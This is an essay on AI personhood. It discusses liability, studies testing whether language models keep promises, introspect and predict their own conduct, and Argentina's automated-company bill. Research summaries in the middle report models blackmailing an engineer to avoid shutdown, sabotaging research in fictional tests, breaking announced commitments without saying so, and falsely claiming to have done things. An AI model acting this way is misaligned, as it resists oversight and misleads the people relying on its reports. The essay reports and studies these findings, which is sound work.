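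List's proposal would allow the diagnostic system if somebody accepted liability for it, but Da Silva considers this unfair. The proposal transfers liability because nobody is fully responsible for what the machine does, so making someone fully liable gives them a burden they don't deserve. A company at least has members who agreed to their legal roles, whereas a machine has no members. A program that keeps learning may also change after release in ways that neither its developers nor the hospital can follow. If the developer's company pays, Da Silva adds, that is ordinary corporate liability and isn't specific to AI.

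The charge of unfairness seems overstated. A company can be required to pay for harm without being blamed for it, and one that chooses to sell a diagnostic system, knows the rules beforehand and keeps the profits can include that cost in its price. Da Silva considers a similar reply and says that List still has to identify who could fairly accept the role. A seller that profits from the system is a reasonable candidate in medicine, but it is less clear that any seller could cover the harm from a mistaken military strike. Da Silva is probably right that the transfer amounts to ordinary corporate liability, but it could still be useful.

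For medicine, Da Silva prefers a no-fault insurance scheme, which would compensate injured patients without making anyone liable for harm they weren't to blame for. This partly overlaps with List's position, since List also expects insurance to cover part of the cost. But a patient misdiagnosed by a machine may also want somebody to explain what went wrong, admit that it shouldn't have happened and change how the system works. An insurance fund can't do that. If the machine can't either, the hospital or the developer has to, much as Air Canada had to answer for its chatbot.

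## Whether present AI systems do what persons do

Even if an artificial agent could in principle be a person, it is a separate question whether any existing system has the necessary abilities. In 2025 and 2026 researchers tested many of these abilities in language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A language model first learns to predict text by training on a huge amount of writing, and further training then shapes how it responds. Developers can turn it into an agent by giving it tools, such as a calendar, and letting it work through a task in many steps.

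### Ward's three conditions

Ward (2025), in *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood*, proposes three conditions that an AI system must meet to be a person. It must have agency, which for Ward means that it adapts its behaviour robustly, in many kinds of environment, to reach coherent goals. It must have a theory of mind, the ability to ascribe beliefs and desires to others, and be able to use this ability in conversation. It must also be self-aware, which Ward divides into four abilities:

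- knowledge about itself, such as what kind of system it is
- self-location, which means knowing that certain facts apply to it and acting accordingly
- introspection, which means learning about itself from internal information and not from its training data
- self-reflection, which means evaluating itself and its goals, and changing as a result.

Self-location is easy to overlook. A system might know that certain assistants should send their users regular updates, but not send any because it doesn't realise that it is one of those assistants.

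Ward judged the evidence inconclusive. Language models did better than people on some tests of theory of mind, but the results depended heavily on the wording of the prompt. The models showed signs of self-knowledge and introspection, but Ward knew of no test of self-reflection.

Ward thinks the three conditions are necessary but may not be sufficient. He builds on Locke, Frankfurt and Dennett, so his list doesn't mention obligations. A system could therefore meet every condition before anyone knew whether it could keep a promise. The abilities on his list still matter for List and Pettit's account, because making and keeping promises depends on most of them.

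### Lasting beliefs and goals

Nobody could rely on what a system said about its plans if its goals changed with every prompt. *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026) gives some evidence that models are more consistent than that. Ten models trained by different companies in different countries chose how to act in a range of scenarios, and the values behind their choices were nearly identical. This doesn't show that any one model's values stay constant, but the models would be unlikely to agree so closely if each one's choices were haphazard.

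AI systems' conduct in games looks less consistent. In *When Agents Lie*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.2, Llama-4-Maverick and Claude Opus 4.6 play six games in groups of five for ten rounds. In each round, every player wrote a private plan, announced what it would do, and then acted. Claude always did what it had announced in a game where the reward depends on the lowest effort any player makes. It departed from its announcement 61.9% of the time in a game where everyone loses unless somebody makes a sacrifice. Llama departed from its announcements 10.2% of the time in one game and 98.6% in another, the lowest and highest of its rates.

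Different behaviour in different games isn't clear evidence of unstable goals, though. A fixed wish to win would also produce it, and someone can be honest at work and bluff at poker for decades.

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, report a more troubling result. They gave Claude Sonnet 4 a story in which an AI could sabotage research. The model misbehaved fairly often when the story called the AI Claude, but considerably more often when the AI had another name. They suspect that under another name the model partly stops acting as the character its safety training gave it and falls back on portrayals of AIs in the fiction it was trained on. If Lena broke her promises more often when people called her by another name, Omar would have good reason to doubt that her intentions were stable.

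### Moral judgement that guides conduct

In fictional dilemmas, models from several companies had done things like blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. Kutasov and colleagues tried to train this behavior out of Sonnet 4. They first trained it on about 10,000 examples of an AI declining to misbehave in similar dilemmas, which reduced misconduct only from 22% to 15%. When the AI in the examples also explained its ethical reasons, misconduct fell to about 3%, and a larger set of these examples reduced it to about 1%.

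They then achieved the same improvement with about a twenty-eighth as much text, in which a user, rather than the AI, faced a dilemma and the AI gave thoughtful advice. Learning to give other people good reasons thus changed what the model did when it could act, which is the kind of connection Pauer-Studer found missing from List and Pettit's account. This is more than one would expect from a machine that had only memorised a list of forbidden acts, though it doesn't show that the model endorses the reasons.

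The improvement doesn't always reach new situations. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had trained on dilemmas much like the test and almost never blackmailed anyone in it, but in unfamiliar situations it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 did. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports the more discouraging result that, on realistic tests of conversation and agent work, it made little difference whether the model was trained on documents meant to encourage good behaviour or bad behaviour. Kutasov and colleagues, by contrast, cut blackmail from 65% to 19% with documents about Claude's principles and stories about admirable AIs. The two companies used different models and documents, so it is hard to say why their results differ.

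Lindsey's team at Anthropic, which studies what goes on inside models, has concluded that this sort of training often generalises poorly (Lindsey 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). Attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The advice-giving result shows that moral training can carry over to new situations, but it can't be assumed to.

Models also fail to follow values they have just stated. *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (2026) used 4,941 scenarios in which models stated their values, reasoned about a situation and then wrote what they would say in it. The dialogue consistently diverged from the stated values, even when the model had reasoned explicitly beforehand. Checking and rewriting the finished dialogue helped more than intervening in the reasoning, which suggests that the reasoning had limited influence on the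 dialogue.

*Knowing But Not Doing* found that the values models claimed corresponded only weakly to the values they acted on, and that the same was true of humans, so it would be unfair to hold this gap against machines alone. Many people, for example, value patience but still shout at their children. On List and Pettit's account, such lapses don't stop an agent from being a person, as long as it can do better when someone points them out.

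### Knowing one's own mind

Asking a model about its inner states is a poor test of whether it knows them, because its training data contains many human descriptions of inner life that it can imitate. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, avoided this problem by changing a model's internal state and checking whether the model detected the change.

In one experiment, Lindsey recorded the activity inside Claude Opus 4.1 as it read text in capital letters, then subtracted the activity recorded for a comparison text to get a pattern for "all caps". Lindsey added this pattern to the model's activity while asking whether it detected an injected thought. The model answered that it did, and that the thought seemed to be about loudness or shouting, before it had written anything from which it could have worked this out. Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 succeeded only about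 20% of the time, even when Lindsey added the pattern in the right place and at the right strength, and they may have made up the other details they gave about their experience.

Another of Lindsey's experiments bears more directly on responsibility. Lindsey made it look as if the model had answered "bread" where the word made no sense, and the model called the word an accident. But when Lindsey also added the pattern for bread to the model's activity just before that answer, the model accepted the word as intended. Apparently the model uses its earlier activity to decide whether an output was its own, roughly as people tell an action from a spasm. But Lindsey could fool the model this way, and it would be much harder to fool Lena.

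*Latent Introspection* (2026) found a much fainter ability in a smaller model that anyone can download. By default, injecting a concept raised the model's chance of answering "yes" only from 0.2% to 0.3%, although better prompts made the effect much larger.

Noticing a thought is different from knowing how one tends to behave. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) tested whether twelve models could predict their own behaviour. They measured how often each model did nine kinds of things, including lying under pressure and misusing tools, in various conditions. They also asked each model to predict its results, and scored the predictions from 0 (no match) to 1 (a perfect match).

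| What the model had to predict | Match with its conduct |
|---|---|
| Its own behaviour, from a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| Its own behaviour, after seeing the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| The behaviour of "capable AI agents in general", after seeing the same questions | 0.28 |

A model's answers about AI in general predicted its conduct at least as well as its answers about itself. Other models' answers about themselves predicted it better than either, with a match of 0.35. The most advanced models were no better than smaller ones at identifying their own tendencies. Models also attributed harmful behaviour to themselves less than to AI agents in general.

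Blandfort and Pawar show that models' reports about themselves are poor. This seems to count against the claim that models can avow anything, since to avow an attitude is to give up the excuse of having misread one's own mind. But Pettit's idea of maker's knowledge weakens this objection. Lena may have no idea how often she is late and still know that she means to come on Saturday, because she has decided to. Whether models' avowals are any better than their reports depends on whether saying that they will do something helps make them do it.

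### Changing one's mind for a reason

A conversable agent changes its mind when it meets a good reason, and ideally only then. Blandfort and Pawar measured how often models gave up a correct answer because the user objected. The models almost uniformly denied that they would do this. Llama-3.3-70B, for example, estimated its own rate at 0% for every subject, but it sometimes gave up correct answers.

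In *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?*, Wei, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested how models respond to evidence and to moral rules. They put six models into simulated office chats in which the assistant has promised someone a small service, such as booking a meeting room called Maple once the agenda is final. In some of the chats, a colleague claims that the promised action is impossible, for instance because Maple is closed on Friday. The sensible response is to check the claim with the available tool. Four of the models did so in at most 35% of such cases, and the best, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, did so in 65%.

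Some models kept their promises more reliably when given a moral principle. Wei and colleagues added a sentence to the instructions saying that a promise belongs to the person who received it, and that only they, or someone they name, can release the assistant from it. With this sentence, GPT-6.1 Sol wrongly dropped its promise on somebody else's word in 7% of cases, down from 28%. The rate for Qwen3.8-27B, a mid-sized model, fell from 64% to 37%, but two of the other models hardly improved. Most people learned this principle from somebody, though perhaps a person should know it already.

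Ward's self-reflection requires an agent to revise its own goals, which is more demanding, and the experiments on Claude don't show it doing this. Kutasov and colleagues decided which values the model should have and trained it accordingly, which is closer to raising a child than to watching an adult reconsider their goals.

### Keeping one's word

The most discouraging study of promise-keeping is *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), in which nine models played a series of one-off games. Each player had a public announcement of what it would do, then chose its action in private. The models departed from their announcements in 56.6% of the scenarios, usually without mentioning in their reasoning that they were breaking their word.

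However, the researchers had assigned the announcements, and the rules didn't make them binding. A model that ignored one was arguably more like a poker player bluffing than like Lena staying in bed on Saturday. In the repeated games, the models did write their own announcements. In the conditions where they broke their word most often, over 90% of the breaches followed a private plan that already named a different action, so most of these broken promises, if they were promises, were insincere from the start.

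But it isn't clear that these announcements were promises. In one game, diners split a restaurant bill equally, so each is tempted to order something expensive. The Llama players repeatedly announced that they would order expensive food and then ordered cheap food, which left everyone better off, so it is hard to imagine anyone objecting. When Shi and colleagues mixed models from different companies, some treated announcements as binding and others as mere talk. This led to unequal winnings in the first round, and the gap lasted for all ten rounds. Pettit's account of commitment relies on speakers openly sharing an understanding of what their words commit them to, and these models had no such shared understanding.

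The private plans may not reveal why the models acted as they did either. Lindsey's team found that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so written plans may become a less reliable guide to why a model acts.

The office chats of Wei and colleagues come closer to ordinary promising. They also test whether an agent knows what it owes to whom, which List and Pettit's account requires and the games leave out. If Ben owes Ana the van, Ana can release him by telling him to keep it, but her neighbour can't.

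Smaller models mostly failed to drop the promise when they should have. When the person who had asked for the room cancelled, Qwen3.5-9B politely acknowledged this but still carried out the promise in 69% of cases. Larger models mostly dropped the promise too easily. GPT-6.1 Sol dropped it in 83% of cases when a colleague with no authority told it to. After the researchers added a paragraph explaining who may cancel a request, GPT-6.1 Sol almost never made this mistake, and it handled 81% of all cases correctly.

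The researchers wrote the promise into the assistant's side of these chats, so they tested whether a model keeps a promise that it appears to have made. Models might be more likely to keep promises they wrote themselves, since Claude sometimes disowned a word that Lindsey had inserted into its response.

Some failures are lapses of memory. *PM-Bench* (Liu and Gabriel, 2026) simulates a week in which an agent goes about daily life and must also carry out 81 tasks at the right moment, such as taking asthma medication at nine in the evening or booking an appointment when a slot opens. The best result across eight models was 65.1%, on a measure that counts both missed and mistimed tasks. Methods that made agents miss fewer tasks often made them act when nothing was due.

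In the study by Wei and colleagues, GPT-6 Luna handled 49% of cases correctly when it had only a paragraph about who may cancel a promise, and 83% when it also kept its own record of its promises. Such a record is a fair aid, since people use diaries and a chess club relies on its minutes.

### Which thing would owe the promise?

Ward asks what exactly would be the person if a system like GPT-4 met his conditions. Each copy might be a separate person, or all the copies might be the same one. It is also unclear whether a copy would still be the same person after a little more training. Ward isn't sure that these questions have definite answers. They become more pressing when a system makes a promise, because someone has to be responsible for keeping it.

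Suppose Lena tells an AI assistant on Monday that she is allergic to shellfish, and it promises to leave shellfish out of every menu it plans for her. On Friday she asks the same assistant for a dinner menu in a new conversation, and the menu includes prawns.

One candidate is the model's weights, the numbers that training produced. The same weights were in use on both days, so if they made the promise, they still owe it. But an ordinary conversation doesn't change the weights, so by Friday they contain no trace of what Lena said. Many other conversations also use them at the same time. If two of these each promised a different customer the last table in a restaurant, the weights would owe it to both, with no way to detect the conflict. Weights also do nothing until a computer runs them, so they are more like a talent that many agents share than like an agent.

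Perhaps the person is the single running conversation. Monday's conversation made the promise, and it can discuss the promise for as long as Lena keeps the conversation open. Friday's conversation never promised her anything, and Monday's can't bind it, just as Lena can't bind her brother by promising that he will help Omar. Monday's conversation would then still owe Lena what it promised but have no way of providing it, so it should have warned her.

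In *Empty Commitments* (2026), Tang, Shen and colleagues measured how often models give such a warning. They call a promise empty if nothing in the system could carry it out, as when a chatbot that runs only when someone writes to it promises to send a reminder tomorrow. They sent 293 requests for later action to models that had no tools and no information about their own limits. Four small models made empty promises, or claimed to have done something they hadn't, in 45.9% of their replies. Tang and colleagues checked their automated scoring against human judgement and concluded that the true figure was at least 31.5%. GPT-6.1 Sol did either of these things in only 4.4% of its replies, and usually said that it couldn't do what the user wanted. It also did the scoring, including for its own replies.

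A third candidate is a long-lived agent, made up of the weights, some tools and a memory that lasts from one conversation to the next. If it stored a note about shellfish on Monday, it can keep the promise on Friday. If it didn't store the note, it still owes Lena a menu without prawns, because forgetting a promise doesn't cancel it. She can show it Monday's conversation, and it can accept the claim, much as a man with amnesia might accept a debt when he sees his own signature. Tang and colleagues found such lapses when they gave the small models a memory tool, with 10.4% of replies reporting a save that hadn't happened.

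This answer also works fairly well when the agent changes. If the developer replaces the weights with a newer model but keeps the memory, the agent is still bound by its promise, just as a company with a new board still has to repay an old loan. If someone copies the whole agent on Wednesday, both copies have the note. Both can leave out shellfish, so for this promise it hardly matters which of them made it. If the agent had promised Lena £50, a sensible rule would let her ask either copy for the money but collect it only once.

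Finally, the person might be the character that the system presents, such as Claude. Lena would probably say that Claude promised, and she meets the same Claude on Friday. The character is also more than a label, since models behaved worse when their story gave the AI another name. If the character is the person, Claude owes her the menu. But a character without a shared memory can't know about a promise to one customer. A character can also appear in two places at once without owing anything to the people there, as Hamlet does when two theatres stage the play on the same night.

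A character could more plausibly have obligations that don't depend on any record, such as not lying to whoever it is talking to. These are like the commitments Pettit thinks people take on silently by going along with shared norms. So the character may explain why people can rely on Claude to be fairly honest in any conversation, but it doesn't explain who owes Lena her menu.

The agent with memory seems the best answer for a theory based on mutual obligation, because the party that makes a promise has to be around later to keep it or answer for it. Rovane's account also supports this answer. On her view, two conversations that share no information would be two agents, because they can't weigh their reasons together, and a common memory could make them one. Whichever answer is right, the company that runs the assistant may also owe Lena something, as Air Canada owed its customer. If she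 wants to hold the agent itself to its word, she has to be able to find it again, which proposals to register AI agents are meant to make possible.

For an agent of this kind, built on one of the stronger models in these studies, the evidence on each function is roughly as follows.

| Function | Verdict | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Lasting beliefs and goals | partly met | Models show consistent values across scenarios in *Knowing But Not Doing*, but Kutasov and colleagues found worse conduct under another name |
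| Moral judgement that guides conduct | partly met | Advice-giving cut misconduct to about 1% for Kutasov and colleagues, but OpenAI found little effect from a related method |
| Noticing one's own states | partly met | The best models detected injected thoughts about 20% of the time for Lindsey |
| Knowing how one tends to act | not met | Models predicted their own conduct no better than that of AI in general, according to Blandfort and Pawar |
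| Changing plans for good reasons | partly met | A stated principle helped some models, but even the best checked only 65% of factual claims for Wei and colleagues |
| Revising one's own goals | unknown | Ward knew of no test |
| Not promising the impossible | met | GPT-6.1 Sol failed in 4.4% of replies for Tang and colleagues, by its own scoring |
| Remembering promises and who may cancel them | partly met | 81% of cases right with a written rule for Wei and colleagues, and a best score of 65.1% for Liu and Gabriel |
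| Keeping one's word when breaking it pays | unknown | Models often broke announcements in the games of Shi and colleagues, but the announcements weren't binding |

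## Personhood as a set of rights and duties that a society confers

An AI agent that can't keep a promise could still become a legal person, as the Whanganui River did in 2017. New Zealand's parliament gave the river a bundle of rights and duties, whereas List and Pettit think a bundle of functions makes an agent a person. A parliament can create rights and duties by voting for them, and some recent writers think societies should approach personhood for AI the same way.

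### Kurki's cluster of legal positions

Lawyers usually define a legal person as anything that has legal rights and duties. The legal philosopher Visa Kurki argues in *A Theory of Legal Personhood* (2019) that this definition doesn't match how lawyers use the term. Laws against cruelty arguably give dogs a right not to be tortured, but few lawyers would call a dog a legal person. American slaves had duties under criminal law, though the law treated them as property.

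Kurki proposes that legal personhood is a cluster of separate but connected legal positions, which he calls incidents. Some are passive, meaning their holder doesn't have to do anything. For example, the law protects a baby's life, lets her inherit a house and forbids anyone to own her. Others are active, such as the power to make contracts and responsibility for crimes, and the baby acquires these as she grows up. An entity is a legal person if it has enough of these incidents, even if it lacks some.

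On this theory, a legislature can let an AI agent hold money without also protecting the agent from being switched off.

### Taking the bundle apart

Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, say that their position resembles Kurki's, but they put more emphasis on how freely societies can rearrange the bundle. As pragmatists, they judge a way of talking by whether it is useful, not by whether it matches some deeper fact. So they ask which rights and duties it would be useful to give an AI agent, and in what circumstances, rather than whether it really is a person.

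This account of personhood is modelled on Elinor Ostrom's work on property. Ostrom studied how communities manage shared resources such as irrigation systems, at a time when most experts recommended either private ownership or state control. She found that communities could often govern these resources themselves. In 1992 she and Edella Schlager also showed that ownership consists of several rights that people can hold separately, including the rights to enter a place, take things from it, keep others out and sell it. A villager may be entitled to graze sheep on a common pasture but not to sell it.

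Leibo and colleagues want to treat personhood as a set of rights and duties that a society can confer separately. A society could let courts penalise an AI agent without giving it a vote, or let the agent sign contracts without deciding whether it is conscious.

Whatever rights and duties a person has, it must be addressable, meaning that others can identify it, communicate with it and make it bear the consequences of what it does. Human beings can be identified by their bodies, names and identity documents, and companies by their entry in a register. An AI agent could also have a register entry, or a cryptographic address, which is a digital identity that only it can prove to be its own. Leibo and colleagues have in mind long-running agents that remember their past dealings, and such an agent is also the most plausible candidate for what counts as one AI agent.

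### The ship, the river and the agent without an owner

Suppose a tanker damages a harbour wall, and the tanker's owner is hidden behind a chain of companies in countries that won't cooperate. Suing the owner may be hopeless, but maritime law allows the harbour to sue the ship. A court can arrest the ship without supposing that it understands anything and, if nobody defends it, sell the ship or its cargo to pay for the wall.

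Unlike the ship's personhood, which consists mainly of what it can be made to pay, the river's consists mainly of what people owe to it. Local Māori regard the river as an ancestor that has shaped their lives for generations, and they owe it care in return.

Leibo and colleagues think that AI agents may need both rights and duties. Their main example is an agent that earns enough to pay its own server costs. A man might set up an agent to sell hotel rooms and then die, and nobody might notice because the agent keeps paying its bills. If three years later it sold Lena a £400 room in a hotel that had closed, Leibo and colleagues would let her sue the agent itself to get her money back. The court could seize the agent's funds or "arrest" its software, much as it would a ship.

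In all three cases, List and Pettit would start with what an agent can do and ask whether this lets it take part in mutual obligation. Leibo and colleagues instead start with a problem that people have, such as a damaged wall with nobody to pay for the repair, and ask whether treating something as a person would help.

Rights and duties are easier to separate than List and Pettit's functions. Those functions depend on one another, since an agent that can't understand a claim can't answer it or knowingly owe anything. But a ship can be liable for damage without being able to own property.

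| | Can it perform as a person? | What could a community usefully confer? |
|---|---|---|
| Arrested ship | no | liability for damage, up to the value of ship and cargo |
| Whanganui River | no | protection, with guardians to speak for it |
| Ownerless AI agent | only if it can understand and answer claims | liability, paid from its own funds |

If the hotel agent can see why Lena deserves a refund, pay her and stop selling rooms in that hotel, it meets at least some of List and Pettit's requirements. If it only matches bookings to payments, it can't owe her anything in their sense. A court could still take £400 from its account, and List and Pettit have no reason to object to that.

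It is less clear why the court would need to call the agent a person, since it could seize the agent's account as ownerless property. Leibo and colleagues reply that legal systems are already organised around persons, so making the agent one gives victims a familiar procedure to follow. This argument from convenience is reasonable, but it depends on how well the procedure would work. A ship is large and has to enter a port sooner or later, whereas an AI agent might move its money and copy itself to another country within minutes. Nobody who built an agent to commit fraud would register it, either.

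It would be simpler to require every AI agent to have a responsible human or company, as List's licensing proposal does for dangerous systems. Leibo and colleagues distinguish between an owner, who can sell or destroy the agent at will, and a guardian, who has to act for its benefit, as the river's guardians do. Guardianship already treats the agent as a limited sort of person. They think that both arrangements will often fail, because owners die, hide behind other companies, or argue that they couldn't have foreseen what the agent did. These failures are a good reason to have a fallback for agents that nobody is responsible for, but not much of a reason to let people release such agents.

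Even a pragmatist has to care about the functions that List and Pettit bundle together, because penalties and complaints will change an agent's conduct only if the agent can respond to them.

### Is all personhood conferred?

Leibo and colleagues say that communities confer every form of personhood, moral as well as legal. If their account covered only legal persons, it needn't conflict with an agency-based account of morally responsible agents. They think that explicit rules such as statutes create legal persons and unspoken norms create moral ones. On their account, something is a person when it is appropriate for strangers to treat it as having rights and responsibilities, and what is appropriate depends on what the community rewards and punishes.

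List and Pettit would say that a community that refuses to treat a slave as a person is mistaken about him, whereas Leibo and colleagues can say that it has adopted a terrible norm. Leibo and colleagues point out that people have learned from painful experience how easy cruelty becomes once people describe others as mere tools, and that the idea of human dignity exists to prevent this. That is a strong reason to condemn slavery. But their view implies that a slave who told his owner "I am a person" was recommending a better norm, not correcting an error. Most people would think he was also correcting an error, and List and Pettit's account explains why.

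*Artificial Persons* (2026) applies the opposite view to citizenship. It holds that political personhood rests on higher cognitive faculties, which only humans are currently known to have. On this view, if AI systems came to have them too, a society couldn't refuse to recognise those systems just because recognising them would complicate life. A pragmatist thinks such complications should help decide whether to recognise them.

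AI systems that people love pose a further difficulty for the pragmatic view. American soldiers in Iraq and Afghanistan gave names and promotions to the small Packbot robots their units used, and some risked their lives to protect them, although they knew that the robots couldn't suffer. Leibo and colleagues expect many more such attachments. A family might spend decades consulting an AI trained on a dead grandmother's diaries and messages, and come to think of it as an ancestor, somewhat as Māori think of the river. Other people would find this absurd, and a limited set of protections might settle the disagreement.

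However, companies can profit from making their products seem lonely or vulnerable, which can create the attachments that lead to such quarrels. Leibo and colleagues therefore advise regulators to focus on reducing conflict among humans rather than on the supposed feelings of machines, and to combine any protections with rules against manipulation. This is sensible for Packbots. But if one of two equally popular machines could suffer and the other couldn't, a regulator who considered only human conflict would treat them alike, which seems wrong.

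### Electronic persons in Europe

In February 2017 the European Parliament passed a resolution on robots that asked for a study of possible legal solutions, including making the most sophisticated robots "electronic persons responsible for making good any damage they may cause". As *Tool or Colleague?* recounts, hundreds of experts in AI and robotics signed an open letter against giving robots any kind of legal personality, and later EU proposals dropped the idea. Baeyaert, an AI ethics researcher, uses this decision to argue for keeping the law centred on human beings.

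*Tool or Colleague?* opposes personhood for AI and contrasts two ways of arguing for it. In 1972 Christopher Stone proposed giving trees and rivers standing in court because he thought the law could help change how people valued nature. He didn't think trees had intentions. Some later writers argue instead that people already deal with AI systems as if they had intentions, and that the law should therefore treat them as agents or even persons. The essay reasonably objects that this turns a convenient way of predicting a machine into a claim about what the machine is. List makes much the same objection to Dennett.

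The essay also quotes the philosopher Mary Midgley, who thought that nothing could be treated as both a tool and a colleague. This is too strict for the law, since shareholders use a company to make money and can also sign contracts with it and sue it for breaking them. The European Parliament suggested electronic persons because it wanted somebody or something to pay for the damage, a reason closer to Stone's than to the later writers'.

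### What Argentina's bill would create

Argentina's government proposed a similar idea in 2026, but through company law. It sent its bill to Congress on 29 May, according to Marval's *Draft Bill to Structurally Reform the General Companies Law*. A few days later, President Javier Milei and his deregulation minister, Federico Sturzenegger, promoted the bill in the *Financial Times*. PYMNTS's *Argentina Drafts Corporate Law That Requires No Human Boss* reports that they called its main innovation the "non-human corporation", a company operated by AI agents or robots, with human shareholders allowed but not required.

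The bill itself uses other names. MDZ's *Ley de Sociedades* quotes Article 14, which defines an "Automated Company" as a company of any type that does business through autonomous algorithms or AI agents and needs no employees or other human staff for its ordinary operation. The company would be liable, with its own assets, for harm its systems cause, and according to Marval it would have to include the word "Automated" in its name. The bill would also create a separate type of company, the decentralised autonomous organisation (DAO), which runs according to rules written into software on a shared digital ledger.

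The AI program wouldn't become a person under either arrangement. As iProfesional's *El Gobierno propone empresas sin empleados que podrán operar con inteligencia artificial* explains, the company would hold the rights, duties and property, and the software would run much of its business. But researchers at the University of Buenos Aires noticed that the proposal's original text would let AI agents replace humans on the board.

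The bill still needs some humans. The Next Web's *Argentina's AI-run companies plan still can't do without humans* (2026) lists those that a DAO would require:

- a legal representative, who signs whatever needs a person's signature
- a promoter, who sets the DAO up and has unlimited liability for its obligations at that stage
- a compliance officer, wherever rules against money laundering apply.

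A director who configures or supervises an AI system would also remain answerable for what it does. But the promoter's liability ends once the DAO is properly registered. If the software later made a costly mistake and no director was at fault, the victims could seek compensation only from the DAO's assets.

Sturzenegger based the bill on an academic proposal by Emiliano Kargieman, who runs the satellite company Satellogic, but the bill leaves out several of the proposal's safeguards. According to Pessarini, in *Milei y su plan de crear un «laboratorio de impunidad artificial»*, Kargieman wanted supervisory bodies, insurance, a human committee that shared the company's liability, and a switch to turn the system off.

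### Where the bill stands

Critics in the Senate focused on the lack of human participation. La Nación's *Senado* reports that Ricardo Nissen, a former head of the companies regulator, told a committee in August that the bill's main purpose was to let business owners escape all responsibility. Eight days later, Patricia Bullrich, who leads the governing party's senators, announced that the bill would be changed to require automated companies to have a responsible person, as iProfesional's *El Gobierno dio marcha atrás con las sociedades automatizadas sin participación humana* (2026) reports.

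Bullrich promised human control, but she also said that the company's board should include at least one *legal* person with the expertise to control automated systems. A legal person can be a company, so unless the final wording prevents it, one automated company might supervise another, and Lena would be no closer to finding a human who could answer her complaint. A rival bill in the other chamber, the Cámara de Diputados' *Régimen de Modernización Societaria, Jurisdicción Ágil y Responsabilidad Humana (SIMOSO)*, also covers automated companies but includes human responsibility in its title.

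The government's bill was still in committee at the end of September, according to Ámbito's *Javier Milei impulsa proyecto para crear empresas sin trabajadores*. By then the companies regulator had introduced some of the bill's less controversial parts by resolution. Companies may now combine unrelated activities and accept crypto-assets as capital, according to Ámbito's *El Gobierno avanzó con varias de las modificaciones que propuso en junio*. The Senate held its last ordinary session of the year on 26 and 27 November, but neither Infobae's *Además de las leyes de Ludopatía I y II, el Senado aprobó* (2026) nor Perfil's *Vandalismo rural y bullying* reports a vote on the companies bill. The ordinary period ended on 30 November, so the government has to put the bill on the agenda of an extraordinary session or wait until next year.

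### Harari's objection and Milei's reply

The historian Yuval Noah Harari answered Milei in the *Financial Times*. According to a Daily Maverick column on the exchange, Harari argued that legal personhood would give AI agents a master key to the financial, economic and political system. He said that human executives fear prison, which means nothing to a machine. Milei had compared the non-human corporation to the Dutch East India Company, which he credits with introducing limited liability in 1602. Harari pointed out that the same company burned down the port of Jayakarta in 1619 and then ruled the region from Batavia for its own profit. He warned that non-human corporations could come to govern Argentina.

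Milei replied that personhood would make AI agents easier to govern. The authorities could monitor a registered company, fine it, disable it, seize its assets or dissolve it, whereas with an unregistered program they would have nothing to act against. Leibo and colleagues make a similar argument about addressability.

Milei's reply deals fairly well with the complaint that there would be nobody to sue, but not with the master key objection. The status that lets Lena sue a company also lets the company buy property, lend money and set up other companies. But a society can grant these rights and duties separately. An arrested ship, for example, is liable for damage but can't buy a second ship. A legislature that only wanted AI agents to be answerable could give them liabilities and very few powers. Argentina's bill instead starts from an ordinary company, which has nearly all the powers a business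 could use.

Harari's objection about prison is strongest against the original text, under which a company might have no human directors. An ordinary company can't go to prison either, but its directors can, so the objection is weaker if Bullrich's amendment puts a human being on every board.

### Companies with almost nothing to lose

Milei assumes in this reply that the company has assets to seize. Claudio Zucca of the European Investment Bank examines this assumption in a paper whose abstract appears in Legal Theory Blog's *Zucca on Personhood for AI Entities* (2026). He treats personhood for AI as a grant of limited liability, and asks when such a grant would still leave people enough reason to be careful.

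Creating an AI entity costs almost nothing, so an owner can divide one business among many of them. Suppose a firm runs 100 delivery robots and has £200,000. If a robot breaks a pedestrian's leg and causes £50,000 of harm, the firm can pay. If the owner puts each robot into its own company with £2,000, the pedestrian gets only £2,000. A minimum capital requirement for each company becomes ineffective because the owner can choose how to divide the business. Zucca finds that even companies with a few units each preserve most of the protection from liability. With five robots and £10,000 in each company, for example, the pedestrian would still get only a fifth of the £50,000.

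The robots may also share the same model. If an update makes all 100 misread a traffic light on the same morning, and each causes £50,000 of harm, the total is £5 million. Even the undivided firm could pay only 4% of that. Insurers can normally cover accidents because most customers don't have one in any given year, but a shared defect produces all the claims at once.

The model's developer is in the best position to prevent this, yet under present rules it bears only a small part of the harm. Zucca compares the developer to a bank that sells its loans to investors, which regulators require to keep at least 5% of the risk. Zucca calculates that an AI developer would have to keep nearly all of the loss that the companies using its model can't pay, and the full harm from its defects if nobody could observe how much safety work it did.

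Copying the rules for insurers would not be enough either. Insurers typically have to hold enough capital to survive all but the worst year in 200. A shared failure that happens once in 500 years is too rare for that rule to cover, so the rule may give a company almost no reason to prevent it. Zucca recommends adding up liability across all the entities that one owner controls, making developers liable for defects in their models, and requiring them to hold capital to pay.

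The objection would be just as strong if the law called these entities something other than persons. It also means that the compensation Article 14 provides for, which comes from the company's own assets, could be worth very little to a victim.

### Rights with an off-switch

A state can dissolve a company that it has created. From this, Alexander and Simon (2026) infer in *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* that turning off an AI system raises no special legal problem if the system is only part of a corporate person. The problem does arise for natural persons, whose personhood the law recognises rather than creates. Alexander and Simon think an AI system might one day qualify as a natural person if it had feelings and could govern itself. They don't believe present language models qualify, and they don't recommend building systems that would. Their standard is stricter than List and Pettit's,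 which an airline can meet without having feelings.

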